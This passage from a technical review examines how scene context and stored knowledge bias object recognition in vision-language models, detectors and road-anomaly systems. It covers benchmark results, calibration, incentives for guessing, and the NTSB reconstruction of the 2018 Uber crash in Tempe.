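The mix of object sizes accounts for only about a fifth of the drop. This probably underestimates the effect of size, because the three size bands are wide, and an ORIC object in the medium band may still be smaller than a typical POPE object in that band. ORIC's objects may also be hidden or in cluttered scenes more often.

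Large objects are a better test because models rarely miss them for lack of pixels. GPT-5 found 94% of the large objects on POPE and 84% on ORIC, while Qwen3-VL-8B found 96% and 85%. ORIC has only about 140 large objects, but chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point drop. Models therefore seem to miss some objects because they are unexpected, though no experiment within ORIC has moved the same object from a likely scene to an unlikely one.

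An absent object has no size, so questions about absent objects that would be likely in the scene avoid this problem. When Li and colleagues asked about absent objects chosen at random, GPT-5 wrongly reported 4% of them as present and Qwen3-VL-8B 3%. When they asked about likely but absent objects, both models wrongly reported about 16%. This is ORIC's clearest evidence that expectations affect the answers.

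Even here, the scene may not be the only cause of errors. CLIP tends to select absent objects that look like something in the picture, so a model that reports a sheep in a field with a cow may have mistaken the cow for a sheep rather than inferred a sheep from the field. Choosing only absent objects that resemble nothing in the picture would separate the two explanations.

The two detectors scored 12 to 15 points lower on ORIC than on POPE, a drop at least as large as that of the best vision-language models. The detectors match regions of a picture to words and do not use a large language model to generate answers. So a system can do badly on ORIC even if it lacks a language model's knowledge of facts. It may have learned the associations from pictures, or the questions may be visually harder.

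Li and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong under all four wordings they tried. Errors based on the overall scene were the most common, at 23 to 25 cases for each of the top three models, and the researchers conclude that the overall scene is the hardest kind of context for models to overcome. But this kind made up about half of the questions in their hand-checked sample as well as about half of the errors they sorted. Only "set completion" questions seem over-represented among the errors. These show most of a set, such as a knife and a fork, and ask about the missing piece. They made up about 11% of the sampled questions and 16–22% of the errors, but that is only 8 to 11 cases per model.

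### Naming replaced objects

A yes-or-no question suggests the object by mentioning it. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, instead marked a region of each picture and asked six models to name what was in it. They used an image generator to replace one object in each of 1,862 photographs, for example replacing a laptop on an office desk with a large ham. The new objects were close to the old ones in real-world size and were strongly, moderately or weakly related to the scene. As a control, they also replaced objects with others of the same kind, such as one laptop with another.

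The models correctly named about 80% of the original objects and of the same-kind replacements, so the editing itself did no harm. They named about 50% of the strongly related replacements and about 40% of the rest. About 30 of the 40 points lost were therefore lost with objects that suited the scene. Context could explain some of that loss, because a laptop is likelier in that spot on the desk than most other office equipment. But the replacements may also have been harder to draw and to name. The 10-point difference between the strongly related replacements and the rest is a cleaner estimate of the effect of poor fit.

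Merlo and colleagues then covered parts of the pictures with random noise. Moderate noise over the surroundings raised accuracy even for objects that belonged in the scene, presumably because it made the target stand out. Accuracy for most of these objects peaked at moderate noise, but accuracy for objects that did not belong kept rising as the noise became strong enough to destroy the scene. This is what one would expect if the scene was misleading the models.

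When moderate noise covered the object, the models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements, even the strongly related ones. They were apparently guessing the most typical object for that place, which is a good strategy in ordinary photographs. The models may also have seen the original photographs in training, since COCO is public, and this could have helped them name the original objects.

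When the object was clear, models did not simply replace an out-of-place object with something that suited the scene. When the smallest of the six models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, named objects wrongly, its names for out-of-place objects were less related to the scene than its names for fitting ones. The object was therefore influencing the answer even when the answer was wrong.

The same small model allowed the researchers to examine its attention. For each layer they calculated

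r = attention to the object's tokens / attention to all the other image tokens

while the model was producing the name. This ratio was generally higher when the model named the object correctly. It was also higher for out-of-place objects than for fitting ones, especially in layers 7 to 15, even among the objects that the model named wrongly. Those failures resemble that of the radiologists whose eyes landed on the gorilla. Attention weights show which tokens a layer draws on, however, and not whether the information changes the answer. An object drawn by an image generator might also attract attention through slight flaws, but Merlo and colleagues found the same pattern in VISIONS, a set of real photographs in which people had physically placed odd objects in rooms.

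### A dog with five legs

Stored knowledge affects models' answers most clearly when a familiar thing is slightly wrong. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of dogs with five legs, birds with three, Adidas-style logos with four stripes, and chessboards with a missing piece. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has. The five models, all from the first half of 2025, answered correctly for every unaltered picture but for only 17% of the altered ones. About 76% of their answers about the altered pictures matched the usual number.

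The average hides large differences. One of the seven tasks used yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing scores 50%. On the other six, the average was about 11%:

| Task | Five models: right | Five models: gave the expected answer | GPT-5: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on animals | 2% | 94% | 5% |
| Elements of car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% | 15% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9% | 89% | 26% |
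| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% | 85% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2% | 93% | 18% |
| Marks in one cell of a patterned grid | 22% | 43% | 18% |

People can see the changes easily. In a test with 78 volunteers, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. After 0.2 seconds, volunteers were right 50% of the time, still far more often than the models, and gave the usual number in 34% of their answers. People therefore also tend to report the expected number when they are rushed.

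The perfect scores on unaltered pictures are weak evidence that the models can count, because a model that always answered "four" when asked about a dog's legs would be right about every ordinary dog. Some of the models may be bad at counting, in which case stored knowledge replaces a missing count rather than overriding a correct one. Vo and colleagues therefore report separately how often the answer was wrong and how often it was the usual number. *CounterCount* (2026) makes the same distinction in testing 16 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5.

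The errors about animals suggest that prior knowledge influenced the models' answers. Careless counting should give three or six legs about as often as four, but nearly every wrong answer was the usual number. Vo and colleagues also tested patterned grids, which they invented so that no model could know them from the internet. The number of marks followed a regular pattern in every cell but one, which typically had one mark too many or too few. Of the models' wrong answers about that cell, 56% matched the pattern. But a model that always miscounted by one in a random direction would match the pattern in half of its errors, so the grids are weak evidence that the surrounding cells biased the count.

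To test whether the background prompted the usual answer, Vo and colleagues removed it. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. In some of the abstract pictures, they changed the background so much that the subject no longer looked like itself, so the gain reflects the loss of clues to what the object was as well as the loss of the scene. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered accuracy by about 4 points. A word doesn't look like three stripes, so it must have acted through what the model had learned about the name.

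Greater size did not help. In both pairs of open models, the larger one gave the usual answer more often (72% against 59% for Pixtral, and 68% against 53% for Qwen2.5-VL). Larger networks generally cope better with misleading backgrounds, but they also store more facts, and here those facts lead to the wrong answer. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on the altered pictures have risen quickly. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 16% correctly and GPT-5 answered 31%. *SABRE* (2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though that figure may include yes-or-no questions, which the earlier averages left out. Those questions are somewhat easier (the 2025 average was 25%), but not by enough to account for most of the improvement.

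Scores on other tests of this kind have hardly risen. ViLP asks models to identify things in pictures that contradict common knowledge. The best score Vo and colleagues list is 70.0%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 70.3%. On VLind-Bench, their best listed score is 89.4%, by GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90.0%. Ambiguous pictures and faulty answer keys may be keeping scores from rising further, or the remaining questions may be hard for the models.

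*SABRE* also introduces a harder test, SABRE-Prior, with 600 automatically generated pictures, on which Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.3%. The test was designed to find blind spots in six current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, so the low score does not mean that such errors are common in everyday use. It does show that a large gain on one set of contradictions may not carry over to another. The rise on the 2025 pictures could reflect better vision or training on similar examples.

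### Taking the scene away

To find out what the scene contributes inside a model, Vilas and colleagues removed it. They took 2,392 objects from Greene's hand-labeled photographs and showed each one twice, once in its original scene and once alone on gray. LLaVA and InternVL then chose the object's name from eight options:

| | In its scene | Alone on gray |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 62% | 71% |
| InternVL | 91% | 76% |

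LLaVA did better without the scene and InternVL did worse. This suggests that the surroundings distract LLaVA and help InternVL, but the answer options could also explain some of the difference. Each wrong option was an object typical of one of the other seven kinds of scene, so a model that recognized a kitchen could pick "stove" without finding the stove. Some of InternVL's advantage with the scene may come from this kind of elimination. LLaVA may have done worse with the scene because the question was ambiguous. It asked which object was in the picture without pointing to it, and a real room can contain more than one of the options, while the gray background left only one object.

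All of these objects were in their normal places, so an unlikely setting cannot explain LLaVA's loss. Ordinary clutter may be enough to cause it.

Vilas and colleagues then measured how much an object's internal representation depends on its surroundings. At each layer of the language model, every image token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed for that patch so far. The researchers took the patches that lay entirely within the object and compared each one's hidden state with and without the scene:

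stability at layer ℓ = average over the object's patches of cos(h with scene, h without scene)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The later layers represent an object with high stability in much the same way with or without a scene around it.

Average stability was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL. It rose from layer to layer in LLaVA and fell in InternVL, so the two models differ in where the surroundings affect the object most. In both, stability was higher for objects the model identified correctly. This relation remained after the researchers controlled for object size, since large objects have more patches and might be both more stable and easier to name. An object one standard deviation above average in stability had about 2.1 times the odds of correct identification in LLaVA and 2.5 times in InternVL.

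This is only a correlation. A picture of a stove may be both easy to name and resistant to its surroundings because it is sharp and typical. Plain gray is also an unnatural background, so the gray itself may cause part of the change in a hidden state. Phase-scrambling, which keeps a scene's overall contrast and mix of coarse and fine detail but destroys its layout, would provide a more natural baseline. Vilas and colleagues say that Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh (2025) used it to test whether vision-language models benefit from coherent scenes as people do.

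When shown a single object on a gray background, LLaVA picked the exact kind of scene 59% of the time, and a kind in which the object can occur 86% of the time. Even when it named the object wrongly, it picked the exact scene 42% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The hidden states of the image tokens at the first layer of the language model already predicted whether it would pick the right scene. This suggests that the model can form expectations about the scene before it has identified the object.

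### When the image and stored knowledge disagree

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) followed the conflict between image and stored knowledge through the layers of three models. They recolored some familiar objects, such as a strawberry made blue, and resized others, so that a fly was bigger than a strawberry. For each picture, they asked one question about the image, such as "What color is this strawberry?", and one about stored knowledge, such as "What color are most strawberries?"

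When the question used "this", the models named the altered color correctly 82–84% of the time, only 0.3 to 4 points less often than they named the normal color. Many of the errors were between neighboring shades, such as gold and orange. When the question used "most", which required stored knowledge, accuracy fell from 84–87% beside a normal picture to 38–47% beside an altered one, because the image often overrode that knowledge and the models gave the color in the picture.

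To see when this happened, the researchers used *early decoding*. A model normally turns only its last hidden state into word probabilities. Early decoding applies that final step to the hidden state h at an earlier layer ℓ:

probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W × norm(h at layer ℓ))

Here W holds a row of weights for each word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In earlier layers, the stored answer ("red") tended to have the higher probability, but the answer from the image ("blue") usually overtook it in the middle or late layers. On color questions about the usual case, such as the color of most strawberries, the leading answer switched at least once in 58% of questions for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. The exact layer of a switch is uncertain because early layers may encode information in a form that the final step cannot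 decode properly.

The researchers also averaged the difference between the hidden states for "this" and "most" questions about the same pictures, then added it to the hidden state at a few middle-to-late layers while the model was answering. When a model had wrongly given the stored color, this changed its answer to the color in the image 90–94% of the time. The opposite change, toward the stored answer, worked only 46–57% of the time. Intervening in the middle-to-late layers can therefore shift the balance between image and memory, and these models shift more easily toward the image.

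Vo and colleagues found almost the reverse with the five-legged animals, and traced the failure to a different point. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision network in a small LLaVA model, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model was right 89% of the time. Yet the model's own answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Bersch and colleagues had found a similar loss in a Vision Transformer.

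Vo and colleagues conclude that the vision network detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with what it has memorized. Their control experiment only partly supports this. They repeated the test with four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number to memorize. The classifier on the last layer was right every time, but the model was right only 66% of the time. So the model failed to use much of the available information even when no memorized fact conflicted with it. The animal classifier may also have had an easier task than counting, because an image generator had added the fifth legs, and a classifier trained on 5,598 such pictures could have learned to detect traces of the editing.

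Models may answer from the image for a blue strawberry but from memory for a five-legged dog because the strawberry provides stronger visual evidence. It is blue in nearly every patch it covers, whereas a fifth leg occupies a few patches and matters only if the model keeps it separate from the other four. The strawberry pictures also had white backgrounds, and removing the background in the dog study made models less likely to give the usual answer. The two studies also used different models. Recoloring the five-legged dogs and asking the same models about the dogs' color and number of legs would show whether the kind of question makes the difference.

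## Whether the errors are confident and whether models notice that something is wrong

A vision-language model that overlooks a train in an office may have high or low confidence in its answer, and it may or may not signal that the picture is unusual. The two are separate. A network can have low confidence about an ordinary chair because the photograph is blurred, and high confidence in a wrong label for a scene that any person would find strange. A car could slow down in response to either low confidence or a warning about the scene, but if the system gives neither, the rest of the car has no sign of a problem.

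### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and so on for every other confidence level. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to weather forecasting. The loosest standard requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. The strictest requires rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on.

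The most common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, which fall into two bins:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
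|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 704 | 88% | 2 points |
| 60% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 points, which looks good. But suppose that ten of the answers in the 90% bin were about out-of-place objects, and only one of the ten was right. For those ten alone, the ECE is 80 points. If the model had been right about all ten, the overall ECE would have been 1.7 instead of 2.6. Mistakes on 1% of the answers can change the overall ECE by at most one point.

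How overconfident a model appears also depends on which pictures are chosen. Among wrong answers accuracy is zero, so any confidence looks excessive. A fair test selects pictures because an object is out of place and counts both right and wrong answers. Even then, poor calibration on those pictures may only mean that the model had no way to tell them apart from the rest. The classifier of cows and camels, for example, was perfectly calibrated overall but wrong whenever the scene was misleading.

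### How confident the wrong answers are

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two photographs of objects in unfamiliar surroundings. Three networks from the mid-2010s gave these top answers:

| Network | Backpack | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | Mashed potato, 55% | Guillotine, 74.4% |
| ResNet50 | Mashed potato, 68% | Turnstile, 53.6% |
| VGG16 | Mashed potato, 60% | Forklift, 9.7% |

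ResNet50's second answer for the backpack was meat loaf, at 30%, so it gave 98% of its confidence to two kinds of food. VGG16 was far less confident about the chair, giving "street sign" 9.5% and "traffic light" 9.1%, almost as much as its top answer. The same network was therefore fairly confident about one out-of-place object and had no clear leading answer for the other. Both photographs are examples of failure, so they show that confident errors happen but not how often.

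A classifier's last step forces the scores for all its labels to add up to 100%, so each percentage shows only how well a label scored against the others. A label can get a high percentage without fitting the object well.

ORIC, which tests models on unlikely objects that are present and likely objects that are absent, gives a rough idea of how expectations affect confidence. Li and colleagues counted an object as reported if a detector's confidence reached 25%. The detector Grounding DINO falsely reported 14.5% of absent objects chosen at random, but 45–47% of absent objects that the scene made likely, depending on which present objects were in the test. A detection at 26% counts the same as one at 95%, so many of these false reports may have had low confidence. Correct reports could have low confidence too. When Li and colleagues raised the threshold to 35% for the other detector, OWLv2,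 its results got worse because it rejected too many objects that were there.

Vision-language models can also state their confidence as a number, but the number may have little to do with the reasoning that precedes it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), a model describes what it sees, reasons to an answer, and then rates its confidence in its vision and in its reasoning from 0 to 10. The researchers varied parts of what the model had written and measured how much the ratings changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the divergence for confidence in vision was 0.1 or less in about 64–73% of cases. For a version trained to be better calibrated, this rose to 70–79%, so its ratings responded even less to the changes. A rating could reasonably stay the same if the model bases it directly on the image, but it is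 still a poor check on whether the model's written description is right.

*VL-Calibration* (2026), which introduced that training method, sorted wrong answers that the model had given with more than 40% confidence. Most came from visual hallucination, in which the model described something absent or misperceived. Others came from faulty reasoning, and in the rest, prior expectations overrode the image. These categories can't show how many errors were due to context, because a ball reported on an empty baseball field would count as a hallucination even if the field had prompted it.

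*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) is closer to the question because it concerns confidence that a particular object is present. It attributes some false reports to language priors that outweigh scarce visual evidence. The researchers altered key parts of images to match different levels of confidence, and training on the altered images reduced calibration error. This training teaches a model to be less sure when the evidence is weak, but the study doesn't test clearly visible objects in unlikely places.

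*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) says that researchers had barely examined whether models that control robots are calibrated. It found that averaging a model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction consistently reduced calibration error.

These four studies are about calibration in general, and measurements on out-of-place objects seem to be scarce. Such a measurement would not be hard to make, because the photographs in which Merlo and colleagues replaced a laptop with a ham already come with versions in which the new object suits the scene. Researchers could record a model's confidence in each name and compute a separate ECE for each version. Until someone does this, it is uncertain whether models are more overconfident about out-of-place objects than about other objects that are equally hard to recognize.

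### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing language models encourages them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose among models and training methods, so over time they select for guessing.

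They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before answering. The average score for a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question:

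| Model | Usual scoring, no check | Usual scoring, with check | Stated penalty of 1, no check | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model, but it lowered every model's score under the usual scoring and raised it only when the instructions stated a penalty for wrong answers. The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. This is good evidence that the models were overconfident on factual questions.

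The experiment shows that scoring affects which methods look worth adopting, but not that scoring caused the models to guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests this causal link more directly by changing the reward for "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without greatly harming performance, particularly in larger models. Both studies used only text questions.

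Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. No pattern determines a person's birthday, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. A well-calibrated model makes these errors because it spreads its answers over dates it can't tell apart. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at this stage, but later training can undo that.

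This part of the argument doesn't apply easily to a picture of a train in an office, because the picture contains the answer. Li and colleagues instead apply the part about scoring. They suggest that when the evidence about the object is ambiguous, training that rewards right answers and gives no credit for expressing uncertainty pushes a model to answer based on the scene.

This explanation assumes that the model is uncertain about the object and would say so if training rewarded it. Neither is obvious. The train was prominent in the picture, and the small LLaVA model miscounted animals' legs even though its vision network seemed to have encoded the right number. A model can apparently fail because it doesn't use the evidence it has, and rewarding it for admitting doubt might not fix that.

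ORIC doesn't test the explanation either. Its questions require a yes or a no, and it doesn't record the vision-language models' confidence or abstentions. A model that had to answer would follow the scene when in doubt, however its developers had trained it, because that is the best guess under Bayes' rule. The two detectors also did badly on ORIC, although they only score boxes and never choose between answering and abstaining.

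Li and colleagues' remedy used the kind of scoring they blame, rewarding right answers and giving nothing for wrong ones. It still raised Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 on ORIC from 79.6 to 82.8. This doesn't refute the argument, because a model can become more accurate while still guessing whenever it is unsure. To test the argument on images, researchers would have to allow "I don't know" and state a penalty for mistakes. If a right answer earns one point, the penalty would have to be more than one point. A blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so with a one-point penalty it would score zero on average, the same as abstaining.

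### Warnings about unfamiliar objects

A system can also look for signs that an input is unlike its training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution* detection. The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence:

anomaly score = 1 − highest probability given to any label

A score of this kind misses the most confident errors. For VGG16, the score is 0.40 for the backpack and 0.90 for the chair, so a program that raised an alarm above 0.5 would flag the chair but accept the backpack as mashed potato.

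Most research on such warnings in driving uses *segmentation* networks, which label every pixel of a street photograph as road, sky, car and so on. The test pictures contain things the network has no label for. The RoadAnomaly test set has 60 photographs from the internet. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one set with varied anomalies and another with small obstacles on the road. Fishyscapes also has two sets, which *OoDDINO* (2025) describes as street scenes with foreign objects added (Static) and roads with small, scattered obstacles (Lost & Found).

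The usual measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection. Researchers lower the alarm threshold until the detector catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measure the share of normal pixels it flags by mistake. The table combines results from *OoDDINO* with those listed in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Mask2Anomaly, UNO and PixOOD are earlier detectors used for comparison in these papers.

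| Detector | RoadAnomaly | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Fishyscapes, Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own confidence | 71.4% | 72.0% | 16.6% | – |
| Mask2Anomaly | 13.2% | 14.6% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| UNO | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| *OoDDINO* | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| PixOOD | 4.3% | 54.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| He and colleagues | 12.9% | 3.5% | 0.6% | – |
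| Mu and colleagues | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.07% | 11.6% |

Confidence alone barely helps detect the varied anomalies, because a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels also flags more than 70% of the normal ones. Newer detectors do far better, but none is best on every test. PixOOD has one of the lowest false-positive rates on RoadAnomaly but flags more than half of the normal pixels on a similar set of pictures.

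These rates are a poor guide to how often a car would brake unnecessarily. On a two-megapixel image, a rate of 2.5% means about 50,000 wrongly flagged pixels, which could be harmless specks or one large phantom obstacle. The test pictures also contain anomalies by design, whereas a car records thousands of ordinary frames for every strange one. A detector can also score well while missing an object. If an elephant covers 99,000 pixels and a brick covers 1,000, the detector can flag 95% of the anomalous pixels without finding the brick. *OoDDINO* therefore also counts found and missed objects on SegmentMeIfYouCan.

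Many false alarms come from scenery. He and colleagues explain that most detectors look for unusual pixels, so an odd cloud or an unusual color in the trees can set them off. Their detector also uses CLIP to compare the image with the names of the known categories, and a region that matches "sky" or "vegetation" gets a lower anomaly score. The segmentation network's confidence still has a 70% weight in the final score. Averaged over three tests, the false-positive rate was 5.7%, compared with 53.3% for confidence alone and 9.3% for Mask2Anomaly. Nearly all the improvement over Mask2Anomaly came from the varied anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan, and the new detector did slightly worse than Mask2Anomaly on small obstacles.

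### Familiar objects in the wrong place

A pedestrian on a freeway would not count as an anomaly in some of these tests. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene collections, notes that the anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan fall outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard set of labeled street photographs. "Person" is one of those classes, so a detector could get a perfect score on SegmentMeIfYouCan without flagging a person in the wrong place. Matching regions to category names, as He and colleagues do, might even make such a person look more normal, because the region would match "person" well.

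Scene context is essential for noticing out-of-place objects. A traffic cone looks the same at the roadside and in the middle of a lane, and only its surroundings make it a hazard. So the context that misleads a system about what an object is can also help it notice that the object is out of place.

Mu and colleagues argue that existing detectors miss such hazards because of the pictures used to train them. These usually contain objects pasted in from other collections, so a detector can succeed by looking for unfamiliar textures. The researchers instead moved objects from the background of Cityscapes photographs onto the road. After people removed pictures with floating objects or wrong perspective, more than 6,000 remained. In these pictures, the moved object's texture is familiar, so its position is the main clue.

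The LARAD detector first marks the parts of the image where the segmentation network's highest class probability is below about 90%. A small additional module then compares neighboring parts of the image and outlines the anomalies. The module's anomaly-searching components draw directly only on the marked parts. This keeps the search on suspicious areas, but the detector could overlook an object that the segmentation network has labeled with more than about 90% confidence. A familiar object in the wrong place is a likely candidate for this error, because the network may recognize it well.

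LARAD's good results on the standard tests do not directly show that it detects familiar objects in the wrong places, because those tests consist largely of unfamiliar objects. Using layout also seems to increase false alarms in some cases. On Lost & Found, LARAD flagged 11.6% of normal pixels, compared with 0.5% for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute this to small, isolated obstacles, for which layout provides little help. By contrast, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that filtering possible anomalies by their location helped most with small hazards. Its method had a false-positive rate 2.4 points lower than a similar earlier method on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacles, but the two differed little on the varied anomalies. Location may be more useful for discarding false alarms away from the road than for deciding whether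 a small patch on the road is an object.

The human mismatch response is closer to what LARAD is meant to do than to what most road-anomaly detectors do. The N300 and N400 brain responses to a mismatch grow stronger even when the object itself is familiar, and the brain then spends longer processing its meaning. An anomaly detector only produces a map of scores, and engineers have to decide whether a high score makes the car look again, slow down or do nothing.

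The vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision directed more attention to objects that did not belong, which suggests that its processing was somewhat sensitive to the mismatch. But Merlo and colleagues asked it only to name objects, so it is unclear whether it could have reported that something was odd. Similarly, a stronger brain response to an out-of-place object in the human recordings doesn't prove that anyone consciously noticed it.

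## Driving: which failures on the road were caused by context

Records from inside a car can help show whether a failure on the road came from a bad decision rule, a wrong or excessive prior, weak object evidence, or the lack of a category for the event. Investigators have published such records for a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. For Waymo's driverless taxis, the main public evidence is the company's own short filings with the US road safety agency.

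### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was approaching in the right lane at 45 miles per hour (mph), with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data the car recorded.

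The software combined lidar, radar and camera data to find an object and labeled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a goal based on the label and the object's position on the road. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, and it changed the car's course only if the predicted path crossed the car's own.

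An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the software also stopped using its earlier positions and started again with no record of movement. The log shows the consequences:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
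| 5.2 | 45 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | – | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
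| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software recognizes the hazard but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds and software plans to slow down |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car therefore detected the woman more than 100 metres away, but in the next four seconds it never predicted that she would cross its path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, which would have worked only if she had stood still. She was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

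### What the location contributed

Location most clearly affected the path the software predicted. Uber's engineers had not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the software gave such people no goal. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow it. These rules amount to a contextual prior about movement, because they predict an object's movement from its location. Engineers wrote this prior into the design, whereas the networks described earlier learned theirs from photographs.

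The failure required both a prior that left out crossing and a design that kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing. The missing goal alone would not have been enough to cause the crash, because the software could predict a pedestrian's path from observed speed and direction, even away from a crosswalk, if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough. It never gave the woman that label. The changing labels alone might not have been enough either, because her earlier positions, if the software had kept them, would have shown that she was moving sideways.

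Even a moderate prior can decide the outcome if the software does not accumulate evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds that an object in the next lane will cross are 1 to 100, and each sighting of it closer to the car's lane favors crossing by 3 to 1. If the sightings are independent, five of them together favor crossing by 243 to 1, which raises the probability to 71%. If the software starts over after every sighting, the evidence never exceeds 3 to 1 and the probability stays at about 3%. Real sightings a fraction of a second apart are not fully independent, so the true gain would be smaller.

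It is less clear whether the location also affected the label. According to the NTSB, because the woman was crossing without a crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her goal. Taken literally, this means the contextual prior affected recognition itself. But the NTSB's technical description doesn't explain how the map could have influenced the label. It describes a classifier that combined data from the three kinds of sensor and gave some tracking methods priority over others. A person walking beside a bicycle also has an unusual shape, and the label "bicycle" was partly right.

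The sensors seem to have recorded enough evidence to identify the woman in time to brake, but the original software failed to use it. After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. It reported that this version labeled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The test was Uber's own, and it doesn't show which change made the difference, because the company had changed many things by then, including keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

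### Why the car did not brake

Once the software had recognized the hazard, its rule for emergency braking caused a further failure. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so in an emergency the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it braked, up to a fixed limit, only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, so the car would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

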